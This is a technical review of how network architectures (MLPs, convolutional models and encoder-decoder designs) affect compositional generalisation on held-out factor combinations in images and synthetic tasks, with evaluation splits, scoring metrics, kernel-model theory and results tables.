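# Inductive biases of network architectures for compositional generalisation: MLPs, convolutional models and encoder-decoder designs compared

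## What recombining learned factors means and how it is tested

Compositional generalisation is the ability of a learning system to handle new combinations of things it has learned separately. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give the example of a network that trains on pictures of yellow apples and green bananas and then has to label a green apple, a combination absent from its training data. Current image networks often get such cases wrong, even on very simple computer-generated pictures. Some researchers study how much architecture, the way a network's units are connected, contributes to these errors.

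The ability matters because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of properties. Shapes3D, a standard collection of small pictures of a solid in a coloured room, varies six properties with between 4 and 15 values each, which gives 480,000 different images. One more property with ten values would make it 4.8 million. With enough properties, no training set can cover every combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, point out that the training data of modern models, though large, covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

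The question of what it means to recombine learned parts predates neural networks. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Rudolf Carnap stated this principle and named it after his teacher, Gottlob Frege. The paper also describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a toy language has ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. A speaker could know the 20 words and a rule for joining them, or could have memorised all 100 sentences, and their responses to those sentences would not show which. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it in others. Tests of neural networks follow much the same plan.

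### Factors and held-out combinations

A *factor* is a property that varies independently in the data, such as shape, size or colour, and each factor has several values, such as cube or ball for shape. A *held-out combination* is a set of factor values that each occur in the training data but never occur together there. Compositional generalisation in the narrow sense is correct behaviour on held-out combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues start from the condition that any combination that can occur in the test data must have zero probability in the training data. This condition alone would allow test items with a colour that is absent from training, so every individual value must also occur somewhere in the training data.

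Only the factors that the task asks about determine whether a combination is held out. If a network has to name an object's size, shape and colour, a small blue cube is a held-out combination only if training included no small blue cube against any floor or wall.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that "combinatorial generalization" has no agreed definition and is sometimes used to mean "compositional generalization". It distinguishes new combinations of features on a fixed set of objects from new sets of objects. Most comparisons of architectures on images concern new combinations of features. *KamonBench* (2026), a test set of Japanese family crests, cites a broader taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues that includes recombining known parts ("systematicity") and several other abilities, such as handling inputs longer than any in training ("productivity").

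### Interpolation, extrapolation and recombination

A test can also use new images whose combinations did occur in training (in-distribution generalisation), a new value between familiar ones (interpolation), or a new value beyond the familiar range (extrapolation). In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. These networks generate an image by removing noise step by step. A request for another circle of radius 12 stays in distribution, a request for radius 12.5 is interpolation, and a request for radius 25 is extrapolation. None of these requests tests recombination, because only one factor varies.

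The possible combinations of two factors can be drawn as a grid with four regions. Region A contains the combinations in the training data. Region B contains the held-out combinations, whose two values both occur in training but never together. In region C one value lies outside the training range, and in region D both do. Sethi and colleagues call success in region B "compositional interpolation". The name is misleading for factors such as colour and shape, because the combinations in region B do not lie between any others.

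This distinction affects how a model is judged. When Sethi and colleagues trained on 75% of a grid of positions and sizes, the object came out the right size in 99.7% of samples in region B, but in only 21.8% when the requested size was itself out of range. A single "generalisation" score combining the two cases would not accurately describe either.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use the same division for image recognition in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. Their composition split could put small hearts and large squares in training, and small squares and large hearts in the test. However, they never split their actual datasets by shape, because shapes such as hearts and squares have no natural order.

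### Inductive bias and architectural prior

The training data do not determine what a network should do on a held-out combination. A network can get a perfect training score by learning shape and colour separately or by memorising every training pair. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 definition, as *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts, covers anything apart from agreement with the training examples that leads a learner to pick one general rule instead of another. According to the same review, Mitchell also proved that a learner without such a bias cannot do better than memorisation.

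Bias has several sources besides the design of the network. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, mention penalties on large weights, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data), the order of training examples and the optimisation algorithm. The *architectural prior* is the part of the bias that comes from how the network is wired. It can be hard or soft. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a restriction bias, which rules some solutions out altogether, and a soft bias, under which the network could represent those solutions but training favours others. Battaglia and colleagues warn that a bias can make performance worse if it does not match the problem, so a stronger prior is not always better.

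Schott and colleagues count extra training data as a bias too. A *from-scratch model* starts from random weights and trains only on the task's own data. A *pre-trained model* has first trained on other data, typically a large collection of photographs. *Fine-tuning* continues to adjust its weights on the task, whereas a *frozen probe* keeps them fixed and trains only a small classifier on the model's features. An experiment that compares a pre-trained convolutional model with a from-scratch MLP varies two biases, architecture and training data, so it cannot show which one caused a difference in results.

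### The networks

An *MLP*, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Each unit uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero. An image enters as one long list of pixel values. The MLP that Camposampiero and colleagues test feeds a 64 × 64 image into a first layer of 90 units. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so that layer needs 12,288 × 90 weights, about 1.1 million. The connections treat neighbouring pixels no differently from pixels in opposite corners. Battaglia and colleagues call the resulting bias very weak because any input can interact with any other.

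A *convolutional model* applies the same small filter at every position of its input. A filter three pixels wide and three high covers 27 numbers in a colour image, so it has 27 weights and a constant, however large the image is. Wilson describes building such a model by starting from an MLP, removing some parameters and forcing others to share their values. If an object moves across the picture, the filter's response moves with it, a property called *equivariance*. A later pooling step, which keeps, for example, only the average response over a region, can turn this into *invariance*, where the output stays the same wherever the object is. Most convolutional models for recognition end with one or more fully connected layers, so they are partly MLPs. ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt, which recur in the comparisons, are deep convolutional models.

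An *encoder-decoder* is a network whose first part turns the input into an internal code and whose second part produces an output sequence or image from that code. The term leaves open what either half consists of, and either half may well be convolutional. At least three designs go by the name:

- A *sequence-to-sequence model* reads one sequence and writes another, as in machine translation.
- An *autoencoder* tries to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow code. Schott and colleagues train several of these, then freeze the encoder and train an MLP to read the factors off a code of ten numbers. The decoder plays no part in that test.
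- An *image-to-image network* turns one picture into another. The U-Net is a common example, and Sethi and colleagues try one as the noise remover inside their diffusion models.

In the plots and tables of Camposampiero and colleagues, "ED" stands for "explicitly disentangled", not "encoder-decoder". "Explicitly disentangled" is their name for a *separate-pathway model*, which has its own sub-network for each factor, such as shape or colour. These models output labels and have no decoder to generate a sequence or an image.

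### How far the test lies from the training data

Some held-out combinations are more novel than others. A small blue cube is less novel if training included small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue balls than if it included no small cubes of any colour. Camposampiero and colleagues measure this with a *similarity index*, c, which is the number of factor values that the hardest test items share with their nearest training item. A lower c means a harder test. With I factors in the task, c = I is in-distribution testing and c = 0 is extrapolation, because some test items then share nothing with any training item. Values from 1 to I − 1 test compositional generalisation. Earlier studies used different values of c, some 1 and others I − 1, which makes their results hard to compare. The composition split of Schott and colleagues has c = I − 1.

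Orthotopic evaluation, named after the orthotope (a box in any number of dimensions), splits the data by reserving some of the values of each factor. Items with at most c reserved values stay in training, and items with c + 1 or more form the test set.

For example, the objects in a dataset could vary in three factors: shape (cube or ball), size (small or large) and colour (blue or red). Small blue cubes could then be reserved for testing.

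| Item | Reserved values | Split at c = 2 | Split at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| small blue cube | 3 | test | test |
| small red cube | 2 | training | test |
| large blue cube | 2 | training | test |
| small blue ball | 2 | training | test |
| large red cube | 1 | training | training |
| small red ball | 1 | training | training |
| large blue ball | 1 | training | training |
| large red ball | 0 | training | training |

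At c = 2 there is only one group of three factors, so a single cell is removed from the training set, the small blue cube. Its nearest training items, such as the small red cube, share two values with it. At c = 1 there are three pairs, small-and-cube, blue-and-cube and small-and-blue. Each pair removes two cells, but the small blue cube belongs to all three pairs, so only four cells are removed in total. The small blue cube now shares at most one value with any training item. The other three test items still share two values with their nearest training items, so c describes the hardest part of the test and not its average.

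Suppose a network combines shape and size into a single code, with unrelated patterns for "small cube" and "large cube", but represents colour separately. At c = 2, this network can label the small blue cube correctly because training included the small red cube and other blue objects. At c = 1, training includes no small cube of any colour, so the network has not learned to link a "small cube" pattern to the right labels. It must fail on the small blue cube and the small red cube, except by a lucky guess, but it can still label the large blue cube and the small blue ball correctly. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore 100% at c = 2 and about 50% at c = 1. The 50% results from complete failure on one pair of values, although it might look like patchy learning.

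For this reason Camposampiero and colleagues call c = 1 "disentangled" compositional generalisation and the range from 2 to I − 1 "entangled". Their paper has two slips here that can confuse readers. A comment in the pseudo-code is written for combinations of c factors, but the formula uses c + 1. The appendix version of the fused example prints c = 1 twice, and the first should be c = 2.

In the toy example, the harder test also leaves fewer cells to train on, four instead of seven. To avoid this on real datasets, Camposampiero and colleagues choose the number of reserved values separately for each c, so that roughly 60% of the images remain for training. On Shapes3D they reserve three of the ten floor colours at c = 1 and eight of the ten at c = 4. This keeps the amount of training data about the same, but the shape of the gap changes with c. Their statement that the differences are "entirely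 attributable" to similarity is therefore a little stronger than the design supports. Other things besides c also make a split hard. The composition split of Schott and colleagues is at the easy end of the index, yet it leaves only about 30% of the images for training.

Another test, pair-wise evaluation, holds out combinations of two factors at a time and trains a separate model for each pair, so six factors require 15 training runs instead of one. Camposampiero and colleagues compared pair-wise splits, which removed about 10% of the data, with orthotopic splits, which removed 40%. Accuracy was 11.6% lower on average on the orthotopic splits, though the broad trends agreed. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) instead sets aside 20% of the object combinations for testing and trains on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest.

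### Exact match and R-squared

*Exact match* is the share of test items on which the network predicts every factor correctly. Camposampiero and colleagues use it as their main score, and their networks choose each factor's value from a fixed list.

Exact match falls as factors are added, even if accuracy on each one stays the same. With 90% accuracy on each factor and independent errors, exact match is 0.9³, or about 73%, on three factors and 0.9⁶, or about 53%, on six. Reaching 90% exact match on six factors would require about 98.3% accuracy on each. Errors need not be independent, however. With six factors at 90%, exact match is still 90% if the errors always fall on the same images, but 40% if they never coincide. An exact-match score therefore means little without the number of factors, and it cannot be calculated from per-factor accuracies alone.

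Schott and colleagues have their networks output a number for each factor and score it with *R-squared*:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

The variance is the factor's variance over the whole dataset. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the error equals the variance, as it would if the network always answered with the factor's average. Answers drawn at random from the factor's own values would score −1 on average, although Schott and colleagues describe 0 as random guessing. Some of their scores are negative, and their plots show these as zero.

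The two measures can disagree widely. Shapes3D has eight equally common object sizes, with a variance of 5.25 when size is measured in steps. A network that is always one step off has an R² of about 0.81 but never predicts the right size. A network that is right 90% of the time but seven steps off in the remaining cases has an R² of only about 0.07. R² also treats categories as points on a line. If three shapes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, confusing the first with the third is penalised four times as heavily as confusing it with the second. A score of 60 in one study is therefore not equivalent to a 60 in the other, and only comparisons within a study are safe.

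Either score should be reported alongside an in-distribution score. If a network fails on new images of familiar combinations, it has not learned the task, so its failure on held-out combinations is not evidence about whether it can recombine factors.

### The image datasets

The experiments repeatedly use six image datasets. Each has labels for the factors behind every image, which makes exact splits possible. The last column lists the factors that Camposampiero and colleagues score.

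| Dataset | What the images show | Scored factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 small binary pictures of flat shapes | shape, scale, horizontal and vertical position |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 rendered pictures of one solid in a coloured room | shape, scale, colours of floor, wall and object |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 photographs of objects on a robotic finger | colour, shape, camera height, background colour, two axes of movement |
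| I-RAVEN | black-and-white panels from visual reasoning puzzles | shape, size, colour (grey level) |
| Cars3D | low-resolution renderings of 183 types of car | type, orientation, elevation |
| CLEVR | higher-quality renderings of simple solids | shape, size, material, colour |

MPI3D also exists in a synthetic version, and Schott and colleagues found similar scores on the two, so its difficulty does not seem to come from real photographs. Some factors are not scored because the image does not determine them. In dSprites, a square turned by 90 degrees gives the same image, so no network could recover its orientation. Schott and colleagues kept orientation in their main dSprites runs, where top scores were roughly 0.70 to 0.95 even on random splits. Most models scored close to 1 once the rotations were limited to less than 90 degrees.

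## What plain MLPs can and cannot recombine

The wiring of an MLP does not distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones, but a wide enough MLP can compute anything a convolutional model can, because training could set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) therefore analyses the architecture together with the training method. The two kinds of network differ in which solutions standard training reaches and how many examples it needs to reach them.

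### Shuffled pixels

Applying the same random reordering of pixels to every training and test image makes the images look like noise to a person. It does not change how well an MLP performs on average over standard random starting weights.

An MLP's first-layer weights start as independent draws from one distribution, so no pixel has a special role. If one network trains on the original images and a second trains on the shuffled ones, the second can start with a copy of the first's weights in which the first-layer weights are shuffled in the same way as the pixels. Every weighted sum is then the same in both networks, and so are the outputs and errors. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight according to the errors and the value of its pixel, so the second network's weights are still a shuffled copy of the first's after every step, and both networks end up giving the same answers.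 Since the shuffled starting weights were as likely as the original ones, neither dataset is harder than the other. The argument works for any depth and width.

With plain gradient descent and normally distributed starting weights, performance also stays the same under any rotation of the input, which mixes the pixels' values together. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, keeps only the symmetry under shuffling and sign changes.

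This symmetry increases the number of training examples a network needs. Li and colleagues analyse a task in which the input is a strip of d pixels, all black except for two white ones. The network has to classify the white pixels as neighbours or as separated by one black pixel. Any learner with the shuffling symmetry needs at least d/10 examples to bring its error rate down to 25%. After only a few examples, most pixels have never been white. Reordering only those pixels leaves every training image unchanged, but it can turn a neighbouring pair in a test image into a separated pair. The learner must therefore treat both test images alike, although their correct labels differ.

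The number of examples a convolutional model needs does not depend on d. Nine are enough for a 99% chance of a perfect score, provided that training finds a convolutional model that fits them. On a strip of 12,288 pixels, which is as many numbers as a 64 × 64 colour image contains, the MLP needs at least 1,229 examples.

Li and colleagues prove that the gap can grow with the square of d for rotation-symmetric training, using a task in which the label depends on whether the first or second half of the inputs has the larger sum of squares. They also tried a similar task on real photographs, labelled by which of two colour channels was stronger. Convolutional models with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently did better than MLPs with up to 10,000 units per hidden layer.

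The symmetry also matters for held-out combinations, which none of these tasks involves. If hearts appear only on the left during training, the network learns about hearts through the weights attached to the pixels on the left. The architecture does not carry this over to the weights on the right. Other training images, such as squares on both sides, might link the two sides, but the MLP would have to learn that link from the data.

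### Recombination with fixed features

Rotation symmetry also means that, for a given training set, the network's answer to a new input depends only on how similar that input is to each training input. Similarity here is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) use similarities of this kind to work out which held-out combinations a simplified network can get right.

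Their first assumption is that the features are fixed. Each input passes through a transformation that training never changes, and training adjusts only a weighted sum of the resulting features. Such a *kernel model* approximates a neural network that is very wide or starts with large weights, because the hidden layers of such a network barely move during training. Its answer to an input x is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

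where K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between x and the training input xᵢ after the transformation, and aᵢ is a number that training assigns to xᵢ.

The second assumption is that the features are *compositionally structured*, meaning that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components (factor values such as red or cube) they share. A red cube is then equally similar to a blue cube and to a red ball, and less similar to a blue ball. Inputs with one on-off switch for each factor value meet this condition, and they still meet it after passing through an infinitely wide network with random weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard this as the best case for recombination, since no component resembles another and shared components are the only basis for generalising.

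With two factors, a held-out combination shares either no component or one component with each training item. It never shares two, or it would not be a held-out combination. Let κ₀ and κ₁ be the similarities in these two cases. The answer to a held-out combination of z₁ and z₂ is then the sum of three terms:

- κ₀ times the sum of all the aᵢ, which is the same for every test item
- (κ₁ − κ₀) times the sum of the aᵢ for training items that contain z₁
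- (κ₁ − κ₀) times the sum of the aᵢ for training items that contain z₂

The second term depends only on z₁ and the third only on z₂. On held-out combinations, the model can therefore only add one value for each component, whatever the training labels were. On training items there is a fourth term, because each item shares both components with itself. This term lets the model fit any training labels, including ones that follow no rule.

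With three or more factors, the sum also includes a value for each smaller group of components that occurred together in training. If training included red cubes but no large red cubes, the sum for a large red cube can include a value for "red cube". Lippl and Stachenfeld call this restriction *conjunction-wise additivity*.

### A sum and an equivalence

In an addition task, each of two symbols has a hidden value between −4 and 4, and the correct answer is their sum. The model is trained only on pairs in which at least one symbol has the value 0. The training data therefore include the symbol for 3 with a zero and the symbol for 4 with a zero, but never 3 and 4 together. If the model's features represent only single symbols, it learns that the first symbol contributes 3 and the second 4, so it correctly answers 7 when they are combined, and it gets every other held-out pair right in the same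 way.

In a transitive equivalence task, the model has to decide whether two items belong to the same hidden class. Suppose the classes are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E and E matches F, and that B does not match E. It follows that A matches C and D matches F, and that A does not match F and D does not match C. These four pairs are the test, where a positive score means a match and a negative score means no match.

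On held-out pairs, the score is a value for the first item plus a value for the second. The scores of the two matching pairs, A–C and D–F, then add up to

f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F)

The scores of the two non-matching pairs, A–F and D–C, are made up of the same four values, so they have the same total as the scores of the matching pairs. The total should be positive for the matching pairs and negative for the non-matching pairs, which is impossible, so the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. More training examples of the same pairs would not help. Transitive *ordering*, in which A beats B and B beats C, looks similar but is solvable, because the model can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

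Naming the factors of an image is the same kind of task as addition. Whether an object is a cube depends only on its shape, so colour need not contribute to the correct score. The theory therefore does not rule out success on held-out combinations of shape and colour if the features already separate the two.

### Failures on solvable tasks

A model can still fail on a task that its additive form allows it to solve. One cause is what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a *memorization leak*. Most networks have features that respond to whole pairs as well as to single components. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and this solution spreads the credit for a correct answer over all the features that help produce it.

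In the addition task, suppose that the features represent each single symbol with strength 0.4 and the pair with strength 0.2. When the model learns that 3 and 0 make 3, two thirds of the answer goes to the symbol for 3 and one third to the pair. The pair's share is useless on a new pair. For 3 and 4 the model answers 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 instead of 7. In general, it multiplies every correct answer by

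m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the strength of a single symbol and p is the number of values that training pairs with everything else. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67. If training pairs the values −1, 0 and 1 with everything, p is 3, m rises to 0.86 and the answer becomes 6. A leak of this sort lowers R², but it might leave exact match unchanged, since shrinking all the scores equally does not alter which label has the highest score.

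Adding layers to a network with random, untrained hidden layers makes its features respond more to the full combination. In the limit of infinite depth, they respond only to the full combination, and the model becomes a lookup table.

The other cause is *shortcut bias*. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate it with a task where a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. Each feature belongs to category 1 or 2. The hardest version leaves out of training every case with the first feature in category 2 and the second in category 1. In the rest, the context alone predicts the answer two thirds of the time. A model can score perfectly in training by relying on this shortcut and memorising the exceptions, but the shortcut is always wrong on the held-out cases. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on those cases, depending on the network's depth and non-linear function. When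 training left out fewer cases, the context predicted only 9 in 16 answers and many more networks succeeded.

The next results come from networks that were not plain MLPs. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained every layer of convolutional models and vision transformers on pairs of digits or photographs placed side by side. An additive model predicted the networks' answers well, and the sums they produced were too small, as the theory predicts. On the hardest context task, the networks scored below chance. The evidence is weaker for more realistic features. In 1,800 autoencoders trained on dSprites, behaviour was still roughly additive on average, but S did not predict the size of the errors.

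### What changes when the features are learned

If training changes the hidden layers, similarity no longer has to depend only on the number of shared components. In the equivalence task, A and C both match B. A network that came to represent A and C alike could apply what it had learned about one to the other, and the proof that it must fail would no longer hold. Lippl and Stachenfeld deliberately exclude such similarities so that shared components are the only basis for generalising. Small starting weights or narrow layers lead to larger changes in the features, but the new features may not be useful. The trained networks in their experiments behaved additively even though they could have learned other solutions, but an additive model can solve the tasks they were given.

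The shuffling symmetry still holds when an MLP learns its features, because the argument for it covers the training of every layer. The MLP therefore still has to learn from data which pixels are neighbours.

### Scaling up tasks and networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested how far ordinary MLPs get when every layer learns and data are plentiful. They built an artificial family of tasks from M modules, each of which is a 16 × 16 matrix of random weights. A task selects up to K modules, multiplies each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together. It then uses the result to turn 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers:

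y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here x is the input, Θₖ is a module, zₖ is its strength, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. The MLP receives x and a description of the task, but never the modules, and has to produce y. A held-out task is a combination of modules that does not appear in training.

There are 906,192 ways to choose six modules out of 32, so memorising every task quickly becomes impractical. Redhardt and colleagues varied the number of available modules (M) from 8 to 32 and the number combined in a task (K) up to 7. They held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks, or up to 99.9% in some runs. Holding out 99% of the 906,192 combinations would leave about 9,000 for training. The standard MLP had four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Other runs used networks with two or four hidden layers and from around 100,000 to more than 10 million parameters.

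Performance on held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With enough data, larger networks did consistently better, even though they had more capacity to memorise. However, training drew new values of x at every step, so the networks never ran short of examples of any training task.

These tasks require more than adding one contribution per module. ReLU acts after the modules are summed, so each module's effect depends on which others are present. A kernel model could capture such interactions only through groups of modules that appeared together in training. The MLPs here could learn their own features, which may explain why they did so well.

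Redhardt and colleagues also prove that an MLP can approximate any task family of this kind with a number of units that grows in proportion to M, whereas memorisation needs a number that grows exponentially. Their proof constructs a network that multiplies module strengths by inputs, using the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and approximating the squares with straight-line segments. The proof does not show that gradient descent will find this network.

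The description of the task mattered surprisingly little. The table gives results for 16 modules, with each task using up to three. The middle columns show how well a linear readout can recover the module strengths, first from the description and then from the network's third hidden layer.

| Description of the task | Readout from description (R²) | Readout from third layer (R²) | Held-out tasks (R²) |
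|---|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The list after a random rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The list scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The list with intervals of values reordered | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Example inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The result for the rotated list fits the symmetry argument, which predicts that rotation makes no difference under plain gradient descent. Redhardt and colleagues used a variant of Adam, for which only shuffling is guaranteed to make no difference. The last three descriptions required larger networks, but these still recovered the module strengths in a linearly readable form. Across networks, linear readability correlated closely with success on held-out tasks. Some networks failed even with the plain list, so a clean description of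 the components is not enough by itself. In those networks, the information became harder to read in the deeper layers.

Scale did not make up for every gap in the training tasks. Networks failed when one module never appeared in training, or when the modules formed two groups that training never mixed. In the second case, two different sets of modules can produce identical training data but different answers on the mixed tasks, so no learner of any architecture can tell from the training data which answer is right. Performance also dropped when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common.

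Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a second family of tasks, in which a network chooses moves in a grid world according to a mixture of preferences. Accuracy on held-out mixtures was about 92% with the linear descriptions and 82% to 84% with the scrambled ones. On the module tasks, attention-based transformers needed fewer training tasks than MLPs to reach the same standard, so architecture affected how much data was needed even where a plain MLP could succeed. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*; "leads" was later weakened to "can lead", which fits the failures better.

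*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that compositional reasoning improved steadily as transformers got larger, but analogical reasoning sometimes got worse. Adjusting the learning rate restored strong performance in the deeper models, so the decline may have come from optimisation rather than architecture.

### From listed components to pixels

These successes seem to conflict with the poor scores of plain MLPs on held-out combinations in images. The main difference is the input. In the simplest version of the module tasks, the network receives one number for each module and only has to learn what the modules do and how they combine. An image has no input that stands for "cube" or "small", so the network must first extract these properties from thousands of pixels, and do so correctly even for combinations it has never seen.

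An MLP can in principle perform this extraction. The module strengths could not be read out linearly from the scrambled descriptions either, yet large networks recovered them. But those descriptions encoded only 16 strengths, and the networks had an unlimited supply of examples. Image datasets are finite, and an MLP has to learn separately what a shape looks like in each part of the picture. The strip task of Li and colleagues shows that the number of examples needed to learn such local patterns can grow with the number of pixels.

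The experiments also differ in scale. The MLP that Camposampiero and colleagues tested on images has 90 units in its first layer, compared with 1,024 in each hidden layer of the standard network for the module tasks. We therefore can't tell from its low scores how well a much larger MLP would do with far more images. More images of the same combinations might not be enough, though, because *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* attributes recombination in vision models more to the diversity of the training data than to its quantity.

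## What convolution builds in, and how convolutional models rank against MLPs on images

A convolutional model automatically treats a heart on the right of an image like a heart on the left, whereas an MLP has to learn to do this from data. This advantage applies to position but not to size or colour. In two large studies of held-out combinations, convolutional models usually scored higher than MLPs, but their lead depended heavily on the dataset, the split and the convolutional model used.

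### Locality, weight sharing and equivariance

Two restrictions, *locality* and *weight sharing*, turn a fully connected layer into a convolutional one. On a one-dimensional strip of pixels x, a filter of width m gives this response at position i:

y[i] = b + w[0] x[i] + w[1] x[i + 1] + … + w[m − 1] x[i + m − 1]

The numbers w are the filter's weights and b is its constant. Locality means that m is small, so each response depends on only a few neighbouring pixels. Weight sharing means that w and b are the same for every i.

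If the whole picture moves s pixels to the right, each pixel of the new strip x′ equals the old pixel s places to its left, so x′[i] = x[i − s]. Putting this into the formula gives

y′[i] = b + w[0] x[i − s] + … + w[m − 1] x[i − s + m − 1] = y[i − s]

The responses have moved by s places and are otherwise the same, a property called *translation equivariance*. It holds for any weights, including the random ones before training, and for a stack of convolutional layers. The derivation uses weight sharing but not locality. Locality is a separate bias, towards patterns that fit inside a small window.

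The table shows a filter of width 2 with both weights equal to 1 and no constant, applied to strips of eight pixels.

| Pattern | Strip | Responses | Largest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid, on the left | 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 |
| solid, three places to the right | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 0 | 2 |
| hollow | 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| solid, twice the size | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 2 2 2 1 0 0 | 2 |
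| hollow, twice the size | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 2 1 0 1 2 1 | 2 |

### What carries over to new positions, sizes and colours

A pooling step that keeps only the largest response gives 2 for the solid pattern in both places and 1 for the hollow one. A network that learns to tell solid from hollow on the left can therefore do it on the right without having seen either pattern there. This is essentially the strip task that Li, Zhang and Arora analysed. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that a shifted copy of a training image gives such a network no new information. The architecture therefore needs almost no further learning to handle a known shape at a new position, even when that combination was held out of training.

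Reporting the position is harder because pooling over the whole strip discards it, so the network needs a later layer with a different weight for each position. In the example, adding a constant of −1 to each response and then setting negative results to zero leaves a single 1, at position 2 in the first row and position 5 in the second. A layer that multiplies each response by its position number and adds up the results would then output 2 and 5. But the network has to learn those position weights from data, as an MLP would. If the same filter responds to squares and hearts, position weights learned from squares also work for hearts. But if hearts activate their own filters and appear only on the left in training, the weights that link those filters to the right side of the image get no useful training.

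One remedy is *CoordConv*, a convolutional model with two extra input channels for each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. This makes positions easy to read but gives up strict equivariance, because the same heart now has different coordinate values in different places.

The last two rows of the table show why convolution does not do the same for size. Moving a pattern leaves the distances between its pixels unchanged, but enlarging it does not. The largest response differs between the solid and hollow patterns at the original size, but is 2 for both at double the size. The network can learn a wider filter for large patterns, but if training never includes a large hollow pattern, the architecture does not determine what the network should answer for one. Equivariance also does not determine the answer for a known shape in a new colour, because a filter has separate weights for the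 red, green and blue values of each pixel and mixes them as freely as a fully connected layer would.

Even for position, the property is only approximate in most real networks, partly because many layers keep only every second response to reduce computation. In the first row of the table, keeping every second response leaves 1 1 0 0, with a largest value of 1. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, the same step leaves 0 2 0 0, with a largest value of 2. Image borders cause further deviations.

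### The 2021 study of composition splits

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models covering 17 approaches. Ten were networks trained from scratch to predict the factors, four were encoders that learned without factor labels, and three were pre-trained models. Each from-scratch network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 images, with three random seeds. The MLP had roughly as many parameters and layers as the plain convolutional model, so these two are the fairest pair to compare.

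The composition split is easy to misread. For each dataset, the paper lists some factor values that occur only in training. An image goes into the training set if it has at least one of these values, and into the test set if it has none. On dSprites the list contains the first 4 of 40 orientations, the first 3 of 32 horizontal positions and the first 3 of 32 vertical positions. The share of images in the test set is therefore

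36/40 × 29/32 × 29/32 = 73.9%

The same calculation gives 72.2% for MPI3D, where the list contains the first 6 of 40 positions on each of the arm's two axes. For Shapes3D, the list contains one value for each of the three colours and one for the viewing angle, which gives 0.9³ × 14/15 = 68.0%. The paper's overview of split sizes lists these three figures under "% train", but according to the text about 30% of the data is used for training, so the two column headings appear to be swapped.

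The lists also show what each test measures. On dSprites, the training images include objects near two of the edges, plus objects at any position in the first four orientations. The test images show objects in the other orientations, away from those edges. On MPI3D, no training image has the arm in the middle of its range on both axes, so many test images probably show the object in a part of the picture where it never appeared in training.

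The table gives R² on the composition splits, multiplied by 100. The second column of scores comes from the rerun with rotations limited to under 90 degrees.

| Model | dSprites | dSprites, limited rotation | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −10.6 | −8.8 | 3.5 | 99.8 |
| Plain convolutional model | 33.1 | 53.3 | 34.7 | 100.0 |
| CoordConv | 67.7 | 99.1 | 27.7 | 99.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.5 | 81.0 | 26.3 | 100.0 |
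| DenseNet | 65.4 | 97.6 | 44.0 | 99.3 |
| Rotation-equivariant model (large) | −8.6 | 26.0 | 45.9 | 100.0 |
| Pixel-by-pixel model | 20.4 | 12.1 | 19.5 | 64.0 |

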